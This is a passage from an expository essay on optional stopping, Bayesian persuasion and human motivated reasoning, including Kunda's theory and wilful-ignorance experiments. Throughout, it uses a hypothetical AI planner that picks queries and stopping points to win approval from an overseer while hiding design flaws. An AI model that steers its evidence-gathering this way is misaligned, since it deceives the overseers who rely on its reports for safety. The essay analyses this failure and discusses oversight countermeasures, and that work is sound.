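Bayes's rule supports the second view. Suppose the log shows a pass, a failure and two more passes, using tests that 60% of safe designs and 40% of flawed ones pass. The probability of getting this log is

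P(these results | type of design) × P(continuing after the first three results and stopping after the fourth | these results).

The planner decides whether to continue or stop based only on the results so far, so the second factor is the same for safe and flawed designs and cancels when the overseer compares them. The probability of safety is 0.60 whether the planner planned four tests from the start or stopped because it had just reached its target.

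The stopping rule does matter if it depends on something the overseer can't see, such as the cues that let the earlier planner avoid conditions in which a battery would fail. In Gandenberger's example, a regulator suspects that Mammona ran an earlier study without reporting it, and that she would have risked a biased stopping rule only if that study had gone badly. Her use of such a rule is then evidence against the drug, even after he accounts for her reported data.

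In a discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the medical statistician Peter Armitage accepted that posteriors do not depend on the stopping rule, but he thought this counted against Bayesian methods. He said that if a man stops an investigation once his results are far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

Conventional significance tests do take the stopping rule into account. They measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers who test once at the 5% level get a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If they test ten times at even intervals as the data come in, and stop at the first significant result, the rate is about 19%. If they keep testing indefinitely, they are certain to get one. Armitage asked whether the same thing happened with Bayesian methods.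 Savage answered that it was as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine, and used the urn to show why.

Savage allowed an exception of a sort. Suppose an observer's prior for the size of an effect spreads widely around zero, and the true effect is very slightly negative. An investigator who keeps sampling can almost certainly reach a point where the data make a positive effect look likely. This didn't worry Savage, because the observer had thought from the start that the effect was very unlikely to be so close to zero. D. R. Cox, another statistician, replied that such a prior partly prejudges the question. Savage agreed that the simple priors they had been discussing often misrepresent what people believe, but saw this as a reason to find better priors.

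*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) discusses the same weakness. It starts with a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, in which an effect was either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve. Sampling stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Across 40,000 runs, the final odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. But Rouder drew the effects from the same prior that he used to calculate the odds.

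Many researchers use a standard prior because it is convenient, not because they believe it describes how large such effects usually are. The odds can then be misleading for effects of a particular size, and stopping whenever one likes can make this worse. With an improper prior, researchers can't run Rouder's simulation directly, because there is no way to draw a number from such a prior. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that researchers can stop whenever they like without a problem only if their prior represents their beliefs at least fairly well.

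A planner can go wrong in a similar way if it misjudges what its tests show. Suppose it assumes that 40% of flawed designs pass each test when in fact 50% do. Under the earlier stopping rule, this mistake would raise the proportion of flawed designs labeled "probably safe" from 44% to 85%. If the planner never gave up, all of them would eventually get the label. With 20 tests fixed in advance, the same mistake would raise the proportion from 13% to 41%. Misjudging the evidence therefore matters more when the planner can stop whenever it likes, even if the world model predicts every test result correctly.

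The statistician George Barnard took a middle position. He had suggested in the 1940s that stopping rules were irrelevant, and Savage, who learned the idea from him in 1952, at first thought it scandalous. By the time of the discussion, Barnard believed this only when choosing among clearly specified hypotheses. If someone sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception and says he will continue until he gets a one-in-ten-thousand result, there may be no definite alternative to compare with chance. Barnard would then consider how long the experiment took, because a result that took very long to get is weak evidence.

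Gandenberger argues that a Bayesian regulator may have good reason to treat Mammona, who stops her experiments when she likes, more strictly even though her stopping rule doesn't affect his posterior. Scientists learn what he accepts and design their next experiments accordingly. By asking for stronger evidence from scientists like her, he can encourage more informative designs.

With the same payoffs as before, the battery overseer's break-even point is 2/3. If he approves everything that reaches 2/3, the planner stops searching there, and its releases are worth nothing to him on average. If he announces that he will approve only at 0.95, the planner has to keep searching until it reaches 0.95, which it can do up to 42% of the time. His average payoff is then about 3.6, close to the 4 he would get if he always knew the truth.

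But the regulator has to stick to the announcement. If the planner brings him a design at 0.80, releasing it is worth 4, so he will be tempted to approve it. A planner that expects him to give in will stop early again. Gandenberger avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator is bound by the policy he announced.

### Persuading someone who knows what is going on

Economists study the same mathematics as a form of persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example, in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 0.30, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 0.50. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the law requires him to report the full result.

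If the prosecutor found out the truth every time, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He gets more convictions with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. A result that points to guilt then raises the probability of guilt to exactly 0.50, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, which is again the ceiling of 0.30/0.50, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

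Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the averaging rule is the only limit on such a sender, who can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior by choosing a suitable investigation. A stopping rule is one practical way to do this, because it turns a series of ordinary tests into a single investigation with two possible results.

Graphing the planner's payoff against the probability shows the best investigation. For the battery planner that earns 10 whenever the overseer approves, the payoff is 0 at every probability below 2/3 and 10 from there upwards. A straight line from 0 at probability 0 to 10 at probability 2/3 has a height of 6 at the prior of 0.40. This is the most the planner can earn on average, compared with 4 from a perfect query. Once the probability reaches 2/3, the planner gains nothing by asking more.

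At a probability of 2/3, a perfect query would be worth 6.7 to the overseer, more than at any other. The planner therefore stops where one more query would help the overseer most. The judge doesn't benefit from the prosecutor's investigation either. She decides correctly 70% of the time with it, and would do just as well by acquitting everyone without it.

The prosecutor chooses his whole investigation in advance, whereas the leader in *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) decides after each result whether to continue. Everything the leader learns becomes public at once, and a second person then makes a decision that affects them both. The paper's examples include a committee chair who decides when to end discussion and call a vote, and a president who chooses the date of an election. In *Too much information* (2008), a news release about the paper, a drug company must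 publish all its findings but can stop running trials once early results are reassuring.

The leader has no hidden evidence. If people know that someone is withholding evidence, they can assume it is unfavourable, but they can't assume this about a test the leader never ran, because he doesn't know the result either. The decision-maker fully understands why he stopped, but still has nothing better to go on than the evidence so far.

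Their model also has a middle option, which changes when the leader stops. Suppose the overseer would allow a limited trial of the battery at any probability from 0.20 up to 2/3, and would reject the design below 0.20. If the probability falls to 0.20, the planner can stop and get the trial, or continue and hope to reach 2/3. Its chance of success is 0.20/(2/3), or 30%, so continuing is worth 3. If the planner values the trial at more than 3, it stops at 0.20. Its designs then get full release 43% of the time and a limited trial otherwise, and the overseer never sees enough evidence to reject one.

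The leader loses much of this power if the decision-maker can investigate too. Suppose the overseer has the original choice between releasing the design and holding it back, but can also learn the truth by giving up 1 unit of payoff. He would investigate at any probability of safety from 2/3 up to 0.95. The planner's best strategy is therefore to continue to 0.95, which lowers its chance of approval from 60% to 42%. The overseer never investigates, but being able to do so gives him the same average payoff as announcing a threshold of 0.95.

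In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the leader's advantage disappears when the decision-maker can check for free. According to USC, their university, they also found that when sources of information compete, each source releases more, and the leader's influence shrinks and sometimes vanishes.

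## Psychological accounts of human motivated reasoning as biased search

Someone who wants to think of himself as outgoing can look for evidence in his own past. He remembers a party he enjoyed and a stranger he talked to on a train, and concludes that he is outgoing. Both memories may be accurate, but he never calls up his memories of the evenings he spent avoiding people, which may also be accurate.

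Kunda (1990) based an influential psychological theory on this kind of search in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She proposed that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for facts that support the conclusion and for rules of inference that lead to it, and they may combine what they find into new beliefs. They feel objective because they don't realise that they have retrieved only some of what they know, or that a different wish would have brought other facts to mind.

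People need a plausible case for the conclusion they want, so if they can't find enough support for it, they accept the unwelcome one. Kunda distinguishes "directional" goals from accuracy goals. People who only want to be right use the facts and methods that seem most appropriate, whereas people with a directional goal use the ones that seem most likely to give the answer they want.

### What people remember when they want something to be true

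The most direct evidence comes from experiments on memory. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to believe that extraversion was an advantage and others that introversion was. They then asked each person for memories of being extraverted or introverted. Those who thought introversion was an advantage listed more introverted memories than the other group and were more likely to list one first. In a second experiment, people led to believe the same thing were quicker to produce introverted memories and slower to produce extraverted ones.

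These wishes changed how people saw themselves, but only within limits. Among people already known to be extraverts or introverts, both groups rated themselves as more extraverted if they thought extraversion was beneficial, but the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Similarly, in a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. These people then rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, which is higher than the usual rating of about −0.45 but far from "very enjoyable".

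Kunda treats both the shift in people's views and its small size as signs of a search. She reasons that people must have left out some of what they knew for their views to shift, and must have consulted the rest for the shift to be so small. She accepts that the shift might instead be small because people compromise between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one. The memory experiments are stronger evidence because they measure what people retrieved.

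A wish can also affect which rules people apply. In one problem, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time and 15% of cabs are green. The probability that the cab was green is then

(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41.

When asked how likely it is that a cab a witness identified as green really was green, most people ignore how rare green cabs are and give a figure that is much too high. But people asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use this information, and gave lower estimates when green cabs were rare. A motive therefore led them to a rule they should have used anyway. As Kunda points out, it is unclear from the experiment whether they looked for a rule that would help their client or simply thought harder.

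She considered the case for biased memory search "by no means ironclad". People might list introverted memories because they want to seem introverted, though this doesn't easily explain the differences in speed. Emotion might also slow down some of their answers, but that doesn't explain the number of memories they list.

Kunda suggests that a wish may bias memory only by determining what people ask themselves. Someone who would like to be an extravert asks, "Am I extraverted?" People generally test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, so he remembers times when he was extraverted. In one experiment, people who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more facts that suggested they were, and judged themselves to be more extraverted, than people who were asked whether they were introverted. Nobody had given them a reason to prefer either answer, so the question was enough to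 produce the bias.

All the findings in her review could have arisen in this way. But she thought that motivation might also make people keep asking questions when they get an unwelcome answer. Someone who dislikes a study may ask whether its method is faulty, then whether the researcher is incompetent, and then whether the results are weak.

### "Can I believe it?" and "must I believe it?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this difference in 1991 as two questions people ask themselves. When they like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for some evidence that lets them. When they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a reason not to.

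Almost any claim has some evidence for it and some against it, so the question a person asks about a claim can determine whether he accepts it. Suppose someone considers five independent pieces of evidence, each of which supports a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4. If he accepts a welcome claim as soon as one piece supports it, he will accept a false one 92% of the time, and if he rejects an unwelcome claim as soon as one piece counts against it, he will reject a true one equally often. Real people are less extreme, and usually accept an unwelcome claim when the evidence for it is strong.

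In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested whether the two questions lead people to look in different places. They first used a questionnaire to classify 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then had to test a rule about a group of monks and rabbis. Some students tested the rule that everyone in the group with low lability had died early, and others tested the rule that everyone with high lability had.

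Each student saw four cards, which had a person's lability on one side and an early or late death on the other. To test the rule about low lability, a student should turn over two cards:

- "low lability", because the other side might say "late death"
- "late death", because the other side might say "low lability"

The card that says "early death" can't refute the rule, because the rule also allows people with high lability to die early. Only about 20% of people solve puzzles of this type, and most of the others overlook the second card. In this experiment, 10% of students chose the right pair when the rule was about the other type of person, but 46% did when it implied that they might die young.

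A second experiment used stereotypes that the students had suggested, such as "all women are bad drivers". Of the students who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose the right cards, compared with 16% of those who tested a negative stereotype about another group. Familiarity with the stereotype doesn't seem to explain the difference, because students who tested a positive stereotype about their own group did no better than the rest.

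Of the human experiments described here, this one is the closest to a planner choosing its queries, because the students chose which cards to turn over and what they wanted to be true affected their choice. But wanting to reject a rule made their search better. Students with a flattering rule searched about as badly as those with no stake in it (14% chose correctly, against 16% to 20%). The experiment is therefore evidence that people take extra care with unwelcome claims, but not that they take less care than usual with welcome ones. The flattering group had only 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

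### Waiting longer for bad news

In three experiments published in 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for information. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of two of the experiments.

In one study, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unfavourable information about him. They could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something good. People who disliked him stopped after a few, Decision Science News reports.

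In the other experiment, people put saliva on a strip of paper to test for an enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group waited longer before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated the test as less accurate.

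Waiting longer for bad news doesn't have to be biased. Suppose that 5% of people have the deficiency, and that a strip that is going to turn green does so within a minute 90% of the time. If green means that someone has the deficiency and the strip hasn't changed after a minute, the probability that he has it is only

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005,

so he can reasonably stop. If green means that he is healthy, the probability is

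0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34.

He is still more likely to be healthy than not, and the strip may just be slow, so he should wait. Someone who expected to be healthy but had no preference would do so too. The battery planner had a similar reason to rerun failed tests when it was already 90% confident that a design was safe. The card experiment is harder to explain this way, because liking a student is poor evidence that he is intelligent.

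### Time and thoughts spent on opposing arguments

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, measured how people divide their effort. In two experiments, 126 and 136 participants read arguments for and against affirmative action or gun control and rated their strength. Taber and Lodge asked them to set their feelings aside and be objective.

Participants who knew a lot about politics, and those who had strong views, spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments against their position than on arguments for it. In the thoughts they wrote down, participants mostly attacked opposing arguments and accepted supporting ones with little criticism. People who knew less and had weaker views treated the two sides more equally.

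Knowledge made the bias worse, which fits the idea of a search, because someone who knows more about gun control has more counterarguments to find. Kunda had suggested in 1990 that even a strong wish to be accurate might increase bias in someone who also wants a particular answer, since harder thinking can produce better justifications.

Participants could also choose whose arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each one. Those who knew a lot about politics chose sources on their own side 70% to 75% of the time.

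Part of this may be reasonable. A person who has read many good arguments for gun control has reason to suspect that a new argument against it contains a mistake, and finding the mistake takes time. But Taber and Lodge also found that people's attitudes became more extreme, especially among those with the most knowledge and the strongest views. If people can predict that reading both sides will strengthen their opinions, conservation of expected evidence implies that their opinions should already be stronger.

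*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart et al., 2009) is a meta-analysis of many experiments on what people choose to read. The odds that people would choose information that agreed with them were 1.92 times the odds that they would choose information that didn't. In a choice between two articles, one on each side, this means choosing the one they agree with about 66% of the time. The preference was weaker for views that people didn't hold with conviction or connect with their values. It reversed when the opposing information was useful for a goal they had. One would expect this reversal from Good's theorem, since information is most valuable to people who will use it to make a decision.

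### Biased weighing and prior beliefs

Other accounts of motivated reasoning don't depend on search. One is that people consider all the evidence but give too little weight to the parts they dislike. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, and nobody was free to skip either. One study concluded that capital punishment deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side was more critical of the study it disagreed with, for example because of its sample size, and the two sides ended up further apart.

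Kunda argues that this still involves a search, because criticising a study means recalling a rule about good research and deciding to apply it. But in this experiment the researchers supplied the criticisms. Before seeing them, participants on both sides had moved towards the conclusion of whichever study they had just read. A later experiment is better evidence for her view. She and a colleague asked people to list, without help, the strengths of a study about caffeine and disease. People who had reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer, although they could still tell its strong points from its weak ones.

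In people, it may therefore be hard to distinguish biased weighing of evidence from biased search for it. This is easier in a planner with a complete log. If the log contains unfavorable answers and the planner ignores them in its conclusion, the fault is in the weighing. If the log contains only favorable answers, the fault may be in the search.

A second account involves no motive. In the 1970s, critics argued that people reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem plausible given what they already believe. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a modern version in which people use a report to judge both the claim and its source.

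Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.80 and thinks a source is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing at random. If the source supports the claim, the probability that it is reliable is

(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 0.62.

If the source denies the claim, the same calculation gives 0.29. He therefore trusts the source about twice as much when it agrees with him, even if he doesn't care whether the claim is true. His confidence in the claim rises to 0.92 if the source supports it and falls to 0.57 if it doesn't. These average to 0.80 when weighted by their probabilities, so he hasn't broken any rule of probability.

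Rigoli says that accounts like this can't easily explain a "backfire effect", in which an opposing message makes people more confident in their original view. This claim is too strong, because people can reasonably become more confident in their view when a capable advocate makes a surprisingly weak argument against it. Researchers also disagree about how often the backfire effect occurs.

Some experiments are much harder to explain without a motive. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference.

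In another experiment, people watched someone get a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected him to be their partner in a later game thought he was better at history than did those who expected him to be their opponent. The researchers had assigned these roles, so the two groups had no reason to start with different beliefs about him.

Kunda concluded that explanations without motivation could no longer account for every self-serving bias. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that motivation is behind any particular example. People's ordinary expectations could account for much of the waiting in the test-strip experiment. They might also have helped students solve the card puzzle, since the students may have found it implausible that they would die young. In another version of that puzzle, the rule was about a drug from a disreputable company. When people were also told to look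 for violations, about 35% chose the right cards, although they had no personal stake in the answer.

### Reasoning as a way to win arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) proposed that human reasoning evolved for use in discussion. On this view, one-sided search is an efficient division of labour, because someone arguing for a position can look for reasons that support it and leave the objections to other people. It causes trouble when a person reasons alone, because nobody else raises the objections. Mercier and Sperber point out that groups that discuss the card puzzle solve it far more often than people working alone.

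This resembles the planner rewarded for a persuasive report. The overseer may still decide correctly if another planner searches for evidence for the opposite conclusion. Rigoli is less optimistic about discussion. He expects groups to reach accurate conclusions only if their members are highly motivated to be impartial, and thinks that otherwise persuasion will produce disagreement and distortion.

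### Accurate inference followed by a convenient choice

Rigoli also offers a computational model in which the bias enters after people have assessed the evidence. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if he exists. Pascal recommended a deliberate choice, but in the model people make such choices unconsciously all the time.

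The model has two stages. In the first, the mind uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. In the second, it calculates

value of believing a hypothesis = Σ P(state of the world | evidence) × value of believing it in that state,

and the hypothesis with the highest value becomes the person's conscious belief. His confidence is the difference between this value and the next highest.

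For example, suppose the first stage gives a person a probability of 0.7 that the climate is changing dramatically. Believing something true is worth 5 to him, and believing something false is worth 2. Accepting climate change is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, and denying it is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9, so he accepts it. Now suppose that his friends ridicule anyone who worries about the climate, which adds 2 to the value of denial whether or not the climate is changing. Denial is then worth 4.9, and he sincerely believes that the climate isn't changing, although his unconscious estimate is still 0.7.

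Merely hoping that the climate isn't changing would make no difference. If a stable climate is worth an extra 10 to him, he gets the 10 in that state whatever he believes, so it adds 3 to the value of both beliefs. The model therefore predicts that people will lean towards whichever belief would be less harmful if wrong, rather than towards wishful thinking in general, for which Rigoli finds the evidence mixed.

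He cites an experiment in which people read about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some are poisonous, then estimated the probability that the child would pick a poisonous one. Their estimates were higher when the child's father could use them to decide whether to put up a fence. This supports the model if the estimates reflect what people believed, but the participants might have deliberately given a cautious figure because a child's life depended on it.

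Without an extra assumption, Rigoli's model would predict that people believe absurd things if the reward is large enough. Rigoli therefore assumes that the value of a belief has an upper limit. In Kunda's theory, people instead stop where they can no longer justify the conclusion. Rigoli also accepts that his model is flexible enough to look partly like a "just so" story.

Kunda's and Rigoli's theories place the bias at different points. In Kunda's, a person reaches the wrong answer because he retrieved only some of the evidence, whereas in Rigoli's he can have all the evidence, assess it correctly, and still believe something else. If Rigoli is right, making accuracy more valuable should help even after someone has seen the evidence. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda describes, telling people that they would have to justify their judgements reduced some common errors, such as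 relying too much on first impressions, but only if he told them before they saw the information. The test is indirect, because these errors didn't favour a conclusion that anyone wanted, but it suggests that care is most useful while people are taking in the evidence.

### A person and a planner, step by step

A person searching his memory is something like a planner querying its world model. Both can get accurate answers and still end up with a misleading selection. A planner can keep a complete log of its queries, but a person has no list of the memories he didn't look for. Memory is also less reliable than an insulated world model. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, people who had come to believe that brushing their teeth was unhealthy reported having brushed less often in recent weeks. They may have remembered fewer occasions, or they may have inferred from their new opinion what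 they must have done. In the second case, motivation affected what they reported remembering as well as which memories they looked for.

A person's scrutiny of an argument corresponds to the planner's computation. The participants who spent longer on opposing arguments were like the planner that reran its simulation only after a failure. But the planner's second run was independent of the first, so it could have improved its estimate by using both results. A person who spends another ten seconds attacking an argument is mostly collecting objections, and may learn little about whether the argument is right.

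A person who stops turning over cards once he has confirmed a low opinion of a student is using a stopping rule. For a planner that updates correctly, conservation of expected evidence limits how much such a rule can bias its beliefs. A person who forgets that he stopped early, or never noticed why, lacks this protection and may treat three unfavorable cards as if he had decided in advance to turn over exactly three.

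The causes can be quite different. Emotion seems to matter a great deal in people. In experiments like the one with the boring task, people normally change their attitudes to fit what they have said. Kunda reports that they didn't after taking a tranquilliser, and that they changed less when they attributed their discomfort to something else, such as a pill. Self-image matters too, since the change disappeared when people had another way to feel good about themselves. Such feelings could direct a search if people drop unpleasant thoughts, as in Byrnes's brain-based account.

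A planner has no discomfort to relieve or self-image to protect, but reward alone can train it not to query its world model about overheating. It also doesn't get tired, so it can run its thousandth query as thoroughly as its first, whereas people make more errors of judgement when they are short of time.

The analogy fails most clearly for beliefs, because people who search selectively can also change what they believe about other things. In the history quiz, those who expected to play against the man with the perfect score also thought that the average student was better at the quiz and that luck played a larger part in it. They had revised their view of the game so that they could think less of him, and could have carried those beliefs into later judgements.

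A frozen world model doesn't change in this way. An overseer who doubts the battery planner's conclusion can query the world model about overheating and get the same accurate prediction as before the search. A person may have no unaltered source to consult. In Rigoli's model, however, people unconsciously keep an accurate estimate, which would make them more like the planner. The planner becomes more like a person if its world model trains on observations the planner chose, or if the planner stores its conclusions and later treats them as evidence. To measure how much selective search alone affects people's conclusions, researchers therefore need experiments that control what participants believe.

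## Experiments on people who search selectively while their beliefs are kept accurate

In some experiments by economists, participants know the exact odds and decide only how much more to find out. If a participant reaches a convenient conclusion, it is probably not because they misjudged the evidence. Of all the research on people, these experiments come closest to testing a planner with an accurate world model. In most of them, the convenient conclusion is that a choice that earns the participant money won't hurt anyone else.

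### A button that shows who gets hurt

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the best-known of these experiments. A participant chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. In one version of the game, A gives a stranger $1 and B gives him $5. In the other, equally likely version, the stranger's amounts are swapped, so A is better for both people. She can click a button to find out for free which version she is playing.

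*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* reports that 74% of participants gave up the extra dollar when they knew from the start that A would hurt the stranger. Someone with these preferences has a good reason to click, because she may learn that she can take the $6 without hurting anyone. But Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% of participants chose an option without clicking.

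By Good's theorem, a person who cares only about the two payments can't gain by leaving the button unpressed. A person who also feels guilty, but only about harm she knew of, can gain. She is like the battery planner that loses reward for a flaw only if its log contains a prediction of one.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. They found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to get the information than when they received it automatically.

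Grossman and Hua found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies of the original game. Nobody has fully explained this variation, and small changes to the wording or screen layout can have large effects.

### How much of the avoidance is selfish

The usual evidence that people avoid the information for selfish reasons is that more of them stay ignorant (44%) than would knowingly take the extra dollar (26%). In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) point out that some people may skip the button because they are confused, inattentive or in a hurry. Exley and Kessler therefore added a control condition in which the decision-maker's payment went to a third person. The odds, button and payment amounts stayed the same, but ignorance no longer helped anyone excuse a selfish choice.

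In six studies, 62% to 73% of participants avoided the information in the usual game, compared with 41% to 56% in the control condition. By this comparison, only 14% to 34% of the avoidance came from a wish to be selfish without looking selfish.

In another condition, the participant received both payments herself. Clicking would have raised her expected earnings from 90 cents to $1.05, because she could then pick the better option every time. Even so, 55% didn't click. When a different group playing the usual game had to choose whether to see the information before going on, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%. Most participants did care about the payments, since 97% chose the option that was better for both people when they knew there was one.

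Grossman and Hua put more weight on strategy, citing experiments in which people readily clicked when ignorance would no longer have excused a selfish choice. But Exley and Kessler's participants often failed to click under those same conditions, so strategy can't be the whole explanation. To tell whether someone skipped a question because of where the answer might lead, a researcher needs to know how often people skip it when they have no stake in the answer. Interpreting a planner's query log requires the same baseline for the planner.

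### Drawing balls with the correct odds on the screen

In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) studied how people direct a search as the evidence comes in, whereas an experiment with one button can only show whether they look. The 496 participants, mostly students, took part at a laboratory in Bonn. Each chose between two options, x and y. One option would take €4 from another participant and the other would do no harm, but the person choosing didn't know which was which. For 250 participants, x also paid €1.25. The other 246 earned nothing extra from either option.

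The researchers told everyone that x was harmless for 7 in every 20 participants, a prior probability of 35%. Before choosing, participants could draw balls from a computerised box. If x was harmless, 60 of the 100 balls were white and 40 were black. If x was harmful, 40 were white and 60 were black. The computer put each ball back before the next draw.

After every draw, the screen showed the correct probability that x was harmless. A first white ball raised it from 35% to 45% and a second raised it to 55%, while a first black ball lowered it to 26%. Participants could draw as many balls as they liked for free. Drawing 100 balls took half a minute and would typically produce 20 more of one colour than the other, changing the odds by a factor of more than 3,000.

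White balls were good news for anyone who wanted the €1.25. Compared with participants who had no money at stake, those who did stopped at a 25% lower rate when they had drawn more black balls than white, and at a 15% higher rate when they had drawn more white balls than black. The total amount of searching hardly changed. The median was six draws with money at stake and five without.

The effect of good news was already visible after one ball. Some groups had to draw at least once, so the researchers could compare all their members after the same first result. After a white ball, 21% of those with money at stake stopped immediately, compared with 3% of the others. After a black ball, 7% of those with money at stake and 12% of the others stopped, a difference small enough to be chance.

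The evidence for the full pattern is moderately strong. The figures of 25% and 15% come from a statistical model that allows stopping rates to differ by gender, reasoning ability and concern for others. In this model, the effect of money differed significantly between good and bad news (p = 0.03). A simpler model without these differences gave smaller estimates that were not significant at the 5% level, although Chen and Heese found that its assumptions didn't fit the data.

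Participants also kept accurate beliefs. After participants had chosen, the researchers paid them to estimate, as accurately as they could, the probability that x was harmless. Most gave the figure shown on the screen, and those with money at stake were no less accurate than the others. The average final probability on the screen was 33% with money at stake and 34% without, both close to the prior of 35%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Money influenced when people stopped, but it didn't make them misread the evidence or raise their average confidence that x was harmless.

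This shows that people can search in a biased way without deceiving themselves about the odds, but not how much everyday motivated reasoning works like this, since people rarely have a screen that corrects their beliefs after each piece of evidence.

### Why bad news makes people keep looking

Chen and Heese explain the pattern with a model of someone who wants the money but dislikes believing that she has probably hurt someone. Suppose the draws so far suggest that x is harmful, so she expects to choose y and earn nothing. She can only gain by continuing, because more black balls would make her surer that y is harmless, and white ones might let her take the money with a clear conscience. She therefore keeps drawing until she is almost certain that x is harmful.

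Suppose the draws suggest that x is probably harmless. She could take the money now, but another run of black balls might make her feel obliged to give it up. So she stops drawing once the evidence is favorable enough, even if she would have liked to be more certain.

Her conscience corresponds to the overseer who approves a battery design once its probability of safety is high enough. Chen and Heese call this self-persuasion because the model is mathematically the same as the prosecutor's investigation in Bayesian persuasion.

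The model can also predict where she stops. Suppose she feels no guilt if her choice is harmless with probability L or more. Below that, her guilt grows with the square of the shortfall, and it reaches G if she is certain of doing harm. Taking the money is worth r to her. Since she stops on the low side only near zero, the two-cutoff formula gives her a chance of p/h of reaching an upper stopping point h from a prior of p. She therefore chooses h to maximise

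(p/h) × [r − G × (L − h)²/L²],

and the best choice is

h = L × √(1 − r/G).

If she is content with 80% certainty and the money is worth a fifth of the guilt she would feel about certain harm, she stops searching at 72%. If it is worth half that guilt, she stops at 57%. Without money at stake, she would stop at 80% certainty in either direction, because being surer wouldn't make her feel better. Economists call this satisficing, or settling for what is good enough.

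The usual explanation of wilful ignorance, that people are protecting their image of themselves as unselfish, also predicts that they will stop searching after good news. But Chen and Heese argue that it doesn't explain why people search more after bad news. If people cared only about results and about not looking selfish, those with no money at stake would find out everything they could, so people with money at stake couldn't search more than them.

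### Why the other person wasn't clearly worse off

In the experiment, 32% of participants who could earn money by choosing the harmful option chose it, compared with 27% of those with no money at stake. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). But with about 250 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so it doesn't rule out that the money led more participants to choose the harmful option.

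The totals conceal two larger changes in opposite directions:

| | Chose the harmful option without money at stake | Chose the harmful option with money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| When x was harmful | 16% | 40% |
| When x was harmless, so y did the harm | 45% | 18% |

People with nothing to gain often stopped early and chose y, which was the safer guess at the start. When x was harmless, this guess cost someone else €4. People who wanted the €1.25 had a reason to keep checking whether x was harmless, and were more willing to choose it on weak evidence.

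Chen and Heese used their data to separate the effect of the search from the effect of greed. They drew final beliefs at random from the group with no money at stake. For each belief, they then drew a random choice from people in the other group who had stopped at that belief. This estimates what people who wanted the money would have done if they had searched like those with nothing to gain.

In this comparison, 38% chose the harmful option. Greed alone would therefore have raised the rate from 27% to 38%, and the altered search lowered it to 32%. The decrease is only just significant (p = 0.046).

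The comparison also assumes that people who stop at the same belief would make the same choice whatever their reason for stopping, which may not be true. With money at stake, someone who stops at 45% after a single white ball may have stopped because she had already decided to take the money. Someone without money at stake may have stopped there because she was bored. Assuming that the second person would choose as the first did could exaggerate the harm in the comparison, and therefore how much the altered search helped.

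The model shows when such a benefit is possible. Without money, a person who is content at certainty L does harm with probability 1 − L. With money, she does harm almost only when she stops at h and is wrong, which has probability

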